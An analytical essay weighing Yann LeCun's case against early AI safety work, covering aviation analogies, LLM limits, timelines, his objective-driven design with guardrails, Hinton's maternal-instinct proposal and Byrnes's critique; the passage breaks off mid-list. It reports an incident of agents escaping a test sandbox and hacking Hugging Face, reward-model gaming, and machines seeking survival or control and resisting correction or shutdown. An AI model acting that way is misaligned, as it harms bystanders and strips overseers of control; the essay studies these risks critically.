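In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun compared defensive AI systems to police, then immediately dismissed the debate as being about the sex of angels. Nobody had designed those defensive systems either, so he had been taking part in that debate himself.

Four years later he applied the argument to regulation. In a *Financial Times* interview that Today in the Markets reposted, he said that regulating the leading AI models would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before jets were invented. He said the debate on existential risk was "very premature" until there was a design that could rival a cat at learning. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* dates the interview to 19 October 2023 and quotes him calling the regulation of AI research and development "incredibly counterproductive".

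In May 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI, where he had co-led research on controlling AI smarter than people, and wrote that the world urgently needed to work out how to control such AI. LeCun replied on X that people first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat", and that such urgency revealed an extremely distorted view of reality. In the post, which Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reprints, he again used the example of 1925 and said that safe jets had taken decades of careful engineering rather than a magical recipe. He expected AI to take years to become as smart as a cat, and more years to become as smart as a person. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* interview, reports that he chose cats because they have a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, some ability to reason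 and an ability to plan.

At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, LeCun, then 65, was less definite. *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that when asked whether superintelligence would arrive in the near term, he answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime. In Seoul that October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said present AI is not clever enough to control humanity. He added that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, as 박 reports.

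The case for waiting differs for debate, regulation and research. A detailed rule for an unknown product can easily be wrong, and companies have to obey it until it is changed. Research that turns out to be irrelevant wastes only money and the researchers' time. The comparison with airlines is therefore a stronger argument against regulation than against research, and Leike was asking for research. LeCun also used jets for opposite purposes, in 2023 to argue that it was too soon for rules and in Seoul to illustrate how safe a technology can be once it has good ones.

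### Aircraft before the jet

LeCun's post implied that no aircraft had crossed the Atlantic non-stop by 1925, but Alcock and Brown had done it in June 1919. That error is harmless, but the great deal of safety work people did on aircraft before the jet is a larger problem for his argument. In 1926 the US Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, under which the government licensed pilots and certified aircraft. When the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952, the industry already had inspectors, accident investigators and a body of knowledge about how aircraft fail.

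Engineers understood metal fatigue long before anybody designed a jet. August Wöhler, a German railway engineer, had studied it in axles almost a century earlier. That knowledge did not prevent two Comet jets from breaking up in the air in early 1954, killing everybody on board. Investigators traced the crashes to fatigue in the pressurised cabin, which stretched slightly on every flight until it cracked. Engineers needed the jet itself to find out where its cabin would crack. This history supports LeCun's case for waiting on the details of a design, but not on the principles of safety or the institutions responsible for it.

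### Which safety work needs the design?

Russell disputed the first premise in the 2019 thread, arguing that a fixed objective is a problem for any machine that optimizes it, however the machine works. For example, the argument about the coffee robot's off switch doesn't assume the robot uses neural networks.

Russell's reply is sound, but it covers only machines that pursue a fixed objective, and LeCun says that present LLMs don't. In *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's transcript of a talk he gave on 8 July 2025, he says that an LLM has only the objective in the user's prompt, which specifies very little. He contrasts this with his own objective-driven design. Russell's warning therefore applies more directly to LeCun's design than to the LLMs he wants to replace, and researchers know enough about his design to begin examining it.

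Bengio claimed that it was not too early to work on safety, even though researchers did not yet have a theory to work from. When another commenter, Yuri Barzov, asked whether people knew enough about humans to build a fault-proof friendly superintelligence, Bengio said no, but added that researchers had "intellectual tools which may lead to solutions. Or maybe not!" He agreed with LeCun that much about future AI was unknown, but he saw this as a reason to do research, whereas LeCun thought it made the discussion empty.

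The best evidence for Bengio's position is a method that Leike helped invent. In June 2017, Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others published a way of training a system from human judgements. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns to predict these choices, and the system then trains to score well with that network. They tested the method on video games and simulated robots, one of which learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. In the same month, researchers at Google published the transformer, the architecture that today's LLMs use. OpenAI combined the two, and in 2022 used human judgements to train ChatGPT. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) credits the method with enabling the rollout of modern chatbots.

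The method could move from robots to chatbots because it needs only behaviour that people can compare. Its main weakness carried over too. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A chatbot trained on human approval can likewise learn to give answers that only look right. Researchers thus found a useful method and one of its faults before they had the system on which both would matter most.

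Other safety work has depended heavily on the design. In the 2010s Yudkowsky's institute studied idealised agents that reason in formal logic, and engineers have found little use for the results in training LLMs. Many developers now check an LLM by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. LeCun wants machines to plan in an abstract internal code, which developers could not check this way. If he is right about the next architecture, some of today's safety research will be obsolete.

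| Work | How far it depends on the design |
|---|---|
| Arguments about what an optimizer has reason to do | Hardly at all, if the system is an optimizer |
| Training from human judgements | Little, as long as people can judge the behaviour |
| Closed test environments and computer security | Little |
| Licensing, inspection and accident reports | The institutions little, the technical standards a lot |
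| Reading a system's written reasoning | Completely |
| Finding faults in a particular network | Completely |

The first premise therefore holds for only part of the work, and LeCun's own practice is evidence against extending it to the rest. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 TIME interview, he said that engineers had not begun to solve the safety problem because they had no good design for a superintelligent system. He then said he had thought about the problem for years and believed that hard-wired objectives would make such systems safe. Whether or not he is right, he had begun the work without a finished design.

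### Are large language models a dead end?

LeCun complains that people misquote him on LLMs. He told the 2025 audience that LLMs are useful, that he uses them himself, and that they are a dead end only as a route to human-level AI. He expects later systems to still include them, because they are very good at turning thoughts into language.

His first reason is that an LLM does the same amount of computation for every word it produces, whereas people think longer about harder questions. If the model has to answer yes or no, it does no more computation for a deep question than for a trivial one. This is correct for a single word, but the model can do more computation by writing more words before it answers. If each word takes one unit of computation, a model that writes 999 words of working before a one-word answer uses 1,000 units. OpenAI had released a model trained to reason in this way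 ten months before LeCun spoke. He partly anticipated the point, saying that people mostly think without writing anything down, except in mathematics and perhaps in coding. In Seoul he named the same two fields as the exceptions to his claim that AI merely reproduces what people already know.

LeCun also thinks that text carries too little information. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest LLMs get from all the public text on the internet. He usually assumes 16,000 waking hours at about 2 million bytes a second, which comes to roughly 100 trillion bytes. The figures are plausible, but they measure the volume of data rather than what anybody learns from it. What a child sees changes little from one second to the next, and children born blind also grow up to be intelligent. LeCun's broader point about text still holds, because blind children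 still touch things, move about and find out what their actions do.

LeCun's remaining reasons concern the physical world. A system that predicts words chooses from a finite list, but no system can predict every detail of a video, and LeCun says that training systems to try did not give them a useful understanding of the world. In Delhi he asked why AI could pass the bar exam and win mathematical olympiads when there were still no domestic robots or self-driving cars, although a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours. Robots are the better example, because driverless taxis already carry passengers in limited areas of several American cities. Developing those taxis did, however, take vastly more than 20 hours of practice.

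His tone has hardened as companies have spent more. At Brown University in April 2026, he said that an industry was investing hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS", according to Brown University (2026). At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, he said there was no path to human-level intelligence through LLMs. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* takes its title from his term for people who disagree.

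Even if LeCun is right, safety work can wait only if systems don't become dangerous before they reach human level and the next design is far away. A machine that can't clear a table may still do serious harm if it can break into computers. And when LeCun spoke at Brown, his company had just raised over a billion dollars to find the next design.

Ng and Russell had disagreed earlier about the same point. Ng said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that the better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. People can see that air will be a problem without knowing the design of the spacecraft. Ng could fairly reply that nobody knew whether the ship would fly, but that reply becomes less convincing as more people pay to build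 the ship.

LeCun traces his disagreement with Hinton to the same premise. He told TIME that Hinton thinks LLMs are smarter than LeCun believes they are, and is more optimistic that they could lead to human-level AI. In May 2023, Hinton wrote on X that he expected machines to overtake human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, but without much confidence. He added that nobody really knows, which is why we should worry now. This argument did not depend on his being right about LLMs.

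Bengio developed this reply in his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He argued that the date of human-level AI is uncertain and that safety research and regulation both take years, so even someone who expects it only in the distant future has a reason to begin. This is a better answer than trying to prove LeCun wrong about LLMs, because it requires only modest doubt about his forecast. LeCun gave some reason for that doubt when he admitted to TIME that the success of LLMs had surprised people in the field, including him. Human-level AI may also arrive later than anybody expects, but finishing the work ten years early would do far less harm than finishing it ten years late.

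### Will there be a warning?

LeCun told the 2025 audience that human-level AI would arrive gradually, and repeated his Munk Debate argument that engineers would first build systems about as intelligent as a rat or a cat. He was arguing partly against Yudkowsky, who he says believes a superintelligent system would escape control as soon as somebody switched it on. LeCun compares that scenario to building the first transatlantic jet and putting a thousand people in it without a test flight.

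Gradual progress would help, but the steps may not come in the order LeCun expects. He himself says that LLMs store and retrieve more knowledge than any human, yet understand the physical world less well than a cat does. If a system can be ahead of people in one field and behind a cat in another, AI will not pass through a rat stage, then a cat stage, then a human stage. People waiting for a machine that understands its physical surroundings as well as a cat does could miss the danger from a system that operates only inside a data centre.

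Progress that is gradual on average can still be sudden in the areas that matter. BetaKit reports that Christiano told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that AI had brought more advances in mathematics during October than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning, which is similar to mathematics but messier and more dependent on computing power. AI that sped up AI research could shorten the later steps on LeCun's ladder, leaving less time to test each one. This is a conjecture, and the need for computing power might prevent it, but LeCun's general remark that AI advances in many fields at once does not rule it out.

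Russell has a more troubling reply, which applies even if AI develops as gradually as LeCun expects. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he describes people slowly losing control as they hand over more and more of the running of civilization to machines. An office worker teaches an AI system to do his job and eventually loses that job, and the same thing happens in governments and universities. As people do less of the thinking, they become worse at it and depend on the machines even more. Every step might look sensible, and there would be no accident to investigate. The weakness of this account is that people can notice dependence and reverse it, and have sometimes done so, but reversing it puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on.

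The fast version of Russell's argument is much less persuasive than the one about slow dependence. He suggests that machines might turn off the sun for a few days, freezing the Earth into a ball of nitrogen and oxygen and killing everyone in about 72 hours. The ground and the oceans hold far too much heat for the air to freeze in that time. The slow version does not need such scenarios, which make it easier for LeCun to call the subject science fiction.

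Finally, people have to recognise a warning when they get one. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini asked LeCun about this and similar incidents, and he said he had "zero concerns" because the agents had done exactly what people had asked and the incidents were "totally preventable". He may be right about the cause, but aviation became safe because engineers treated preventable accidents as a reason for concern. If every AI failure is simply put down to bad engineering, it is hard to say what would count as a warning.

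### Do builders have reason enough?

Companies have strong reasons to make safe products. Airlines lose customers when their passengers die in crashes, and LeCun is right that no sane manufacturer would sell an untested jet. TIME added an editor's note to his account of how jets became safe, pointing out that thousands of passengers had died during the trial and error.

Even in aviation, good reasons to build safely have not always prevented disasters. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX jets crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software responding to one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had decades of experience, a regulator and strong commercial reasons to avoid this, but it was also in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. Zador and LeCun's "Don't Fear the Terminator" appeared six months after the second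 crash.

Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed LeCun before an audience in 2025, objected that the jetliner industry is one of the most regulated in the world and AI one of the least. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driving does have to pass tests and win official approval, and that chatbots don't have to because they pose little risk of major harm. This is a reasonable defence of lighter rules for chatbots. By making it, he also concedes that regulators, and not only the self-interest of builders, make dangerous products safe.

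LeCun's comments to Forlini about the Hugging Face attack weaken the premise further. He said that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, were "leaky and horribly designed", and that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, some of the richest companies in the world built bad sandboxes despite having every reason to build good ones. The victim was also a bystander, and harm to bystanders affects a company much later than harm to its customers does. Russell had raised this problem of externalities in 2019. Building a secure sandbox requires no knowledge of the next architecture, so LeCun was criticizing companies for neglecting safety work they could already have done.

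Some people building AI no longer claim that ordinary incentives are enough to make it safe. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as saying that a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to leave the "default path". A company that does so alone may fall behind, so each company can sincerely want safety and still fail to provide it.

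### How much time do LeCun's own dates leave?

LeCun said that machines might match or surpass people in pretty much all domains "possibly within the next decade". Five years was the shortest time he could imagine for "at least being on a good path" to human-level intelligence. He said it could take ten years or more, and would probably take more, because it is almost always harder than researchers think. The summary that Digital Watch printed above the transcript is less careful. It says he expected human-level AI in five to ten years, and some readers in 2025 came away with that idea.

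On his most optimistic assumptions, researchers might find the right path in July 2030 and reach human-level AI by about 2035. If safety work starts when the design is known, it has only the time between those dates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the work would take one team eight years without stopping.

| Share of the work that needs the design | Finished if work starts in 2025 | Finished if work starts in 2030 |
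|---|---|---|
| All | 2038 | 2038 |
| Half | 2034 | 2038 |
| A quarter | 2033 | 2038 |

Suppose safety work takes eight years and the design is known five years before release. If all the work needs the design, LeCun is right that people can only wait, and they will finish three years late. If only half of it does, a team that starts early enough to do the other half first will finish with a year to spare. With a longer gap, all the work could wait for the design. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on his turbojet in 1930, and the first jet airliner entered service 22 years later, which left ample time for eight years of work. The gap was much shorter for LLMs, since ChatGPT reached the public less than five and a half years after the transformer appeared.

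Nobody knows how long safety research for human-level AI would take, but the available examples do not support starting late. In 2023 OpenAI gave the team that Leike co-led four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence, but disbanded it within a year. Training from human judgements took about five years to go from simulated robots to a mass product. The off-switch game models only one human and one robot, yet eight years after it appeared in 2016, researchers were still finding conditions under which its reassuring result fails. Laws also take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but it did not enter into force until August 2024, and many of its duties were to apply later.

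If AI needs decades of refinement, as jets did, then LeCun's own estimate of how long safety work will take is the longest of all. He would answer that engineers do this work while they develop the product, so they need not finish it before the first human-level system exists. Aviation engineers worked this way, and his answer is fair if the early failures are survivable. His confidence therefore depends on those failures being small, because people would already be using the machines during the decades of refinement.

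In the same talk, he said that how to design the objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem", and that he did not want to minimize its complexity. That statement and the dates he gave could, on their own, reasonably lead a researcher to start work on the problem at once.

### What they said about the time left in late 2026

LeCun still thought there was plenty of time. He told the magazine *Le Point* that AI more intelligent than people was a very long way off, according to Clubic's *IA : non, le bain de sang dans l'emploi n'aura pas lieu*. He compared this to self-driving cars, which were promised as almost ready in the mid-2010s and were still not ready ten years later. At VivaTech he had ruled out "a country of geniuses in a data center next year", borrowing Amodei's phrase, but someone could agree with that and still expect one in 2030. He has not publicly reconciled his remark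 in Delhi about his lifetime with the decade he had thought possible seven months earlier, although "possibly" allows for both.

Bengio told the news agency AFP in September that humanity was already "losing control" of AI, and he asked for guardrails like the controls on nuclear arms, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The governments of Canada and Germany have given his non-profit, LawZero, 300 million Canadian dollars to build AI that people can trust, which is work that LeCun thought premature in 2019.

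Hinton relied on Christiano but left out some of his qualifications. Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and a "material risk" within six to eighteen months. Hinton repeated only the shorter period. Christiano also said the risk depended on what people do, and gave a takeover about a 50% chance if companies built as fast as they could and nobody intervened. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Hinton said he would take the message to a group of government leaders that Friday and see how they reacted. According to Common Dreams, he had recently warned that the US Congress had "maybe a year" left to act.

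If a law proposed in November 2026 took as long as the EU's AI Act, it would enter into force in early 2030. Christiano's three years would be over by then, and it would be a few months before the earliest date on which LeCun could imagine researchers being on a good path to human-level AI.

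## Building submission to humans into the machine

LeCun's June 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, is the fullest account of the design he now calls objective-driven AI. He said that almost all of its ideas had also come from many other researchers, and he expected that making it work would take many years. He believes people could build obedience into such a machine and so stay in charge however clever it became.

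### How the machine would plan

A perception module turns camera images and other sensor readings into a list of numbers that represents the current state of the world. An actor module proposes actions, and the world model predicts the states they would lead to. A cost module gives every state, real or predicted, a number that LeCun compares to discomfort, and the machine acts to keep this number low. A configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

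The cost module has a fixed part and a part that learns. Engineers write the fixed part, the intrinsic cost, which might be high when a robot overheats or when somebody nearby is in pain. The other part, the critic, is a neural network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The machine stores past states and the intrinsic costs that followed them, and adjusts the critic until its predictions match. Suppose the intrinsic cost rises only when the battery is almost empty. After enough examples, the critic should assign a high cost to walking away from the charger with 10 percent left, although the intrinsic cost has not risen yet. Running the world model far into the future is slow, and the critic lets the machine avoid doing so.

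To plan, the machine goes through these steps:

1. The perception module estimates the current state, s[0].
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T − 1].
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one at a time: s[t + 1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total, and the machine repeats steps 3 to 5 until it finds a good plan.
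6. The machine carries out the first action, or the first few, and starts again from what it now perceives.

Control engineers have used this method for decades with models they wrote by hand, but LeCun's machine would learn its world model and part of its cost function.

If C(s) is the cost of a state, planning with guardrails means choosing the actions that

minimise C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]),
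subject to Gₖ(s[t]) ≤ 0 for every guardrail k and every step t.

Here Gₖ is a number that rises above zero when a state breaks guardrail k. The second line makes guardrails hard constraints, as LeCun has done more recently. In 2022 he treated them as terms within the cost:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

The IC terms are the separate drives in the intrinsic cost, the TC terms belong to the trainable critic, and the configurator sets the weights u and v. Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* likewise lists breaking a hard-coded constraint as one source of the machine's discomfort, along with damage to the machine.

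### A robot with a kitchen knife

Suppose a robot has to carry a knife across a kitchen, and its objective is to take as little time as possible. A guardrail requires the blade to stay at least 0.8 metres from people. The direct route takes four seconds but passes 0.5 metres from someone at the sink. A longer route takes seven seconds and stays 1 metre away. The guardrail excludes the direct route, so the robot takes the longer one.

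If the guardrail is only a cost term, the robot will come too close whenever keeping its distance would cost more. Suppose the penalty is 20 for each metre by which it comes too close. The direct route then costs 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 10 and the longer one costs 7, so the robot still takes the longer one. But if somebody leaves a chair in the way and the longer route now takes 12 seconds, the robot takes the direct route. If the configurator sets the penalty's weight to zero, the penalty no longer affects the robot's choice. LeCun saw this danger and warned that adjusting the intrinsic cost in complex ways could make the machine's drives, including the terms that serve as guardrails, hard to control. His later version is an improvement because it uses hard constraints, which avoid this problem.

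Now suppose the world model overestimates the distance to the person by 0.4 metres. It predicts that the direct route will pass 0.9 metres away, which satisfies the guardrail, so the robot takes that route and carries the knife past the person at 0.5 metres. The planner has followed its rule, because the rule applies to predicted states rather than actual ones.

Planning again after every action helps, because the robot may see the person better as it gets nearer, correct its estimate and stop. This works for errors that shrink as the robot approaches, but not if the perception module fails to recognise a crouching child as a person. Engineers can also add a safety margin. If the robot must predict a distance of at least 1.2 metres from the person, it rejects the direct route even with the error. But the longer route passes only one metre away, so the robot also rejects that route when its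 model is accurate, and it can't chop the onions.

A more thorough search makes the problem worse. Suppose the robot considers 100 fast routes, all too close, and the world model has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly judging each one safe. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. With 1,000 routes it is over 99.99 percent. The planner selects for speed, so it will choose a wrongly approved route if there is one. A planner that searches more routes therefore needs a more accurate world model to be equally safe.

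LeCun's 2022 design also lets the machine act without planning. Because planning is slow and occupies the only world model, he suggests training a separate network to imitate the plans and then act directly on what the machine perceives. He compares this to a skill that a person no longer has to think about. In this mode, the machine chooses its actions without using the world model or the cost. It may run the world model for one step, but only to improve the model by comparing its prediction with what happens. A robot that learned to carry knives this way would have learned to keep its distance in the situations it had practised, but nothing would check its next movement in a new one. To keep LeCun's promise that every action satisfies the guardrails, engineers would have to add such a check, which would slow this mode down.

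### The obedient staff member

LeCun explained in posts on X in 2023 why he expected machines to obey. In one, according to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he wrote that people would remain the apex species after AI had overtaken them in every domain, because intelligence has nothing to do with the urge to dominate. He promised that engineers would design AI to be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". In another, which Harrison Dupré quotes in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, he pointed out that political, business and military leaders often have advisers smarter than themselves, and asked why anyone should then feel threatened by leading smarter machines. He wrote that evolution had given people drives for dominance or submission, and that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate."

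The critics Harrison Dupré quotes compared LeCun's claims about people to the pseudoscience once used to justify slavery and colonialism. LeCun answered that he did not believe in any natural hierarchy, and that the existence of hierarchies in human societies does not make them preordained. Harrison Dupré considered this a contradiction, but people could inherit drives to lead and to follow without inheriting a particular rank. The quarrel had little to do with AI, because whether engineers can write a drive to submit into a machine does not depend on whether humans have one.

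The comparison with staff is weaker than LeCun suggests. A minister's advisers may be loyal, but laws, rivals and colleagues also restrain them, and none of them could run the country alone. Generals under the same restraints have still overthrown the governments they served. LeCun would reply, correctly, that a machine need not have a general's ambition. But then the comparison gives no independent reason for confidence, and the case for safety depends entirely on the drive that he says engineers will "simply" hardwire.

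He also left open which humans the machine should submit to. If its owner orders it to lock a guest in the cellar, its drive to submit conflicts with its drive for empathy. If both drives are hard constraints, the planner may find no plan that satisfies them, and doing nothing would disobey the owner. If they are cost terms instead, the outcome depends on their weights. Most people would want the machine to refuse, so submission cannot always come first.

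### Hinton's mothers

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025, Hinton said that trying to keep machines permanently subservient would not work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes his reason, which is that smart agents will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. Olds and Russell had put this argument from instrumental convergence to LeCun six years earlier.

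Hinton proposed giving machines something like a maternal instinct instead. He called a mother controlled by her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He argued that most superintelligent mothers would not want to get rid of the instinct, because they would not want us to die. In effect, he was using one of Bostrom's subgoals, preserving an agent's present goals, to make the machine safer.

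TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* reports that LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was "basically proposing a simplified version" of what LeCun had been saying for years. LeCun meant objective-driven AI, in which the two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. He would add many simple ones, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm when people are nearby, "especially if you're holding a kitchen knife." He said these guardrails would do for machines what instincts do for animals, and that evolution had hardwired parents to protect, and sometimes defer to, their young. The Decoder also reports his remark that humans and many other species tend to befriend helpless creatures of other species, including ones they might otherwise eat.

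Both men want to give the machine a lasting concern for people, and both take evolution as evidence that this is possible. But they disagree about who would be in charge.

| | LeCun | Hinton |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the machine's goals | People, for each task | The machine, out of concern for people |
| Why its attitude would last | Engineers make it impossible to change | The machine would not want to change it |
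| If a person asks for something that will hurt them | It obeys, unless another guardrail forbids it | It may refuse, as a parent would |
| What a mistake in the design might lead to | Obedience to the wrong person, or a rule that misses its target | Misguided care that the machine protects from correction |

A baby has only limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at night, but it doesn't decide where the family lives or whether it gets vaccinated. Hinton's proposal therefore gives up LeCun's promise that people will still be the boss. Describing the proposal as a simplified version of submission overlooks this difference.

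Hinton's reason for rejecting submission is incomplete. Staying alive and gaining control are useful for reaching other goals, so a machine pursues them only if its constraints allow it. If a guardrail against taking control works, the planner discards every plan that involves taking control, however useful. Hinton also needs the claim that a machine much cleverer than its designers will find plans that satisfy the guardrail as written but not as intended. The routes that the world model failed to catch in the kitchen example show how this could happen without malice.

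His own proposal has a similar weakness. Engineers may get the instinct slightly wrong, for example by making the machine value people's safety so highly that it never lets them outdoors. A machine that preserves its goals would protect this mistake as firmly as it would the right instinct. Natural selection also took a very large number of generations to produce parental care, and mothers who neglected their young left fewer descendants. Engineers would like to produce it with fewer failures. Bengio proposes an AI without goals of its own, which avoids the choice between machines that act like servants and machines that act like mothers.

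### How would a rule recognise empathy?

Digital Watch's summary of LeCun's July 2025 talk calls machines with built-in guardrails "safe by construction". Byrnes had examined this idea in May 2023, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how advanced AI will work and agrees that the design could lead to machines that people can steer, but he argues that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost.

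Byrnes points out that some of LeCun's suggested drives would work against human control. LeCun had suggested curiosity and, for robots, equivalents of pain, hunger and instinctive fear, which would respond to things like dangerous heat and low power. Byrnes argues that a machine with a drive against hunger has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it recharging, and that a curious one has a reason to free itself from people who give it dull work. In 2019 LeCun and Zador had reassured readers that machines lack a survival instinct because they never evolved. Three years later LeCun's own design gave robots a rough equivalent of that instinct, because robots are expensive. Byrnes adds that leaving out these drives would not solve the whole problem, because curiosity may be needed for learning and because a goal such as designing a better solar cell leads to similar subgoals.

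LeCun would offset these drives with social ones. He suggested that a machine could enjoy human company and praise, feel good when it perceives joy in people nearby, and find their pain unpleasant. He gave no further detail, so Byrnes tried to work out how an engineer might do it. In his version, people watch video from a robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a human is praising the robot, whether the people nearby are happy and whether anybody is in pain. The engineer trains a network to predict the ratings, combines them into one score, freezes the network and puts it into the intrinsic cost.

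Byrnes then imagines a machine that straps people to beds and keeps them on a heroin drip. They are happy and close to the machine, and they keep thanking it. The frozen network might give this scene an excellent score on every question. He doesn't think this exact outcome follows automatically, but he guesses some failure of this kind would be fairly likely. At least, he sees no strong reason to expect that it won't happen.

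Learning can go wrong in two ways in this example. The frozen network learned from ratings of ordinary scenes, and nobody knows how it will score a scene unlike those. The critic learned from the costs of past situations but has to predict the costs of plans that nobody has tried. If it was trained only on situations with grateful people in comfortable surroundings, it may learn to associate low cost with gratitude, comfort or both, and nobody could tell which from that data. Mistakes by either network are more dangerous because the machine searches for plans with unusually low predicted costs, which include both good plans and plans that a network has misjudged.

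A reader objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's internal representation, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce the first problem but said it would make the ratings harder to produce, because the representation includes the machine's interpretation of a scene, which human raters cannot see. If somebody is physically comfortable but miserable, the right score may depend on which of these the machine is attending to. Byrnes also noted that the world model goes on learning after engineers have frozen the intrinsic cost. If a number in the representation stops indicating a person's pain and comes to indicate something else, the unchanged rule against causing pain will no longer protect anyone.

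Another reader suggested training separate networks to translate the machine's internal states into readable text, and slowing the world model's learning so that people can keep up and the rules can be kept up to date. The reader thought the model's high-level concepts might have to stay almost unchanged for five years at a time. This might work, but it would remove much of the appeal of a machine that learns about the world as it goes along. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum discussion of a talk LeCun gave at MIT, mentions someone who spent several weeks on the design and proposed having the machine learn good conduct from an LLM, but found the result unconvincing. This approach would also have made the machine's behaviour depend on the kind of AI that LeCun considers uncontrollable.

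Byrnes asked LeCun and his colleagues to work on the problem, and asked LeCun to say publicly if he thought it was worth working on. LeCun seems not to have joined the discussion beneath the essay. In his 2025 reply to Hinton, he again proposed an empathy guardrail but did not explain how a machine would measure empathy. He did say in July of that year that nobody had yet worked out how to design the objectives and guardrails, which concedes Byrnes's main point but does not address the details of his argument.

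Byrnes acknowledges in the comments that the design has one advantage. Separating the world model from the critic gives engineers a known place to look and intervene, even if nobody can read the numbers inside each part. A pure LLM has no such separation. This could improve safety for simple physical rules. If engineers can independently measure the distance between a blade and the nearest person, for instance with a laser, then a rule about that distance needs only one learned concept, that of a person. They have no comparable instrument for measuring submission or empathy, the two guardrails LeCun considers most important.

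Fixing the intrinsic cost permanently creates another difficulty. LeCun wrote in 2022 that it must be "not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)", so that the machine cannot drift towards bad behaviour. In 2019 he had insisted that people must be able to change a machine's objective whenever it has bad effects. He could reconcile these positions by letting engineers replace the intrinsic cost while the machine is off. That would work only if the machine's drive to submit to humans made it let them switch it off. If the mistake is in that drive, the machine may not let them switch it off to correct it.

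Byrnes argued that researchers don't have to wait for a future design to begin work on the intrinsic cost, because LeCun's sketch already contains enough detail. He compared the project to breeding a new intelligent species, and said that nobody would treat whether the species cared about humans as one detail among many. If researchers solve everything else first, he argued, they might publish a recipe for capable, selfish machines before anyone knows how to build kind ones.

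### What LeCun's side has built by 2026

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, had raised over a billion dollars by April 2026. The published research on his design is mostly about perception and prediction, which he has described as the main obstacle to progress. He told Manyika that he was devoting all his efforts to systems that find an abstract representation of what they observe and make predictions in it.

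LeCun favours the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, for this. A JEPA learns a representation that leaves out unpredictable detail, and predicts how that representation will change instead of predicting every pixel of a video. His example is the gas law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature and volume but leaves out the positions of individual molecules. The risk is what researchers call collapse, in which the network makes prediction trivially easy by representing everything the same way.

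Leaving out detail may be a problem for guardrails, because a rule can refer only to things that the machine represents. LeCun told Manyika that animate objects are much harder to predict than inanimate ones. It is fairly easy to predict where a person will be in half a second, but not whether they will suddenly turn round. Training that rewards predictability therefore does less to make the machine represent some of the facts about people that a knife guardrail would need.

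### When does a learned model match the world?

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) examine when a representation recovers the real variables behind what a machine sees. The answer affects whether a guardrail can refer to the real state of the world, though the paper is not about safety and doesn't mention guardrails. LeCun's affiliation on the paper is New York University, not AMI Labs.

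In 2025, LeCun and Balestriero introduced LeJEPA, a way of training a JEPA-style network. The network receives two related views, such as two nearby frames of a video. Training makes the representations of the two views as similar as possible while making the full set of representations follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The second requirement prevents collapse, because a network that represented everything the same way would produce a single point instead of a bell curve.

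Klindt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best possible network recovers the true variables exactly, apart from a rotation or reflection. The conditions are:

- The true variables, such as positions or angles, vary independently of one another.
- Both views follow the same statistics.
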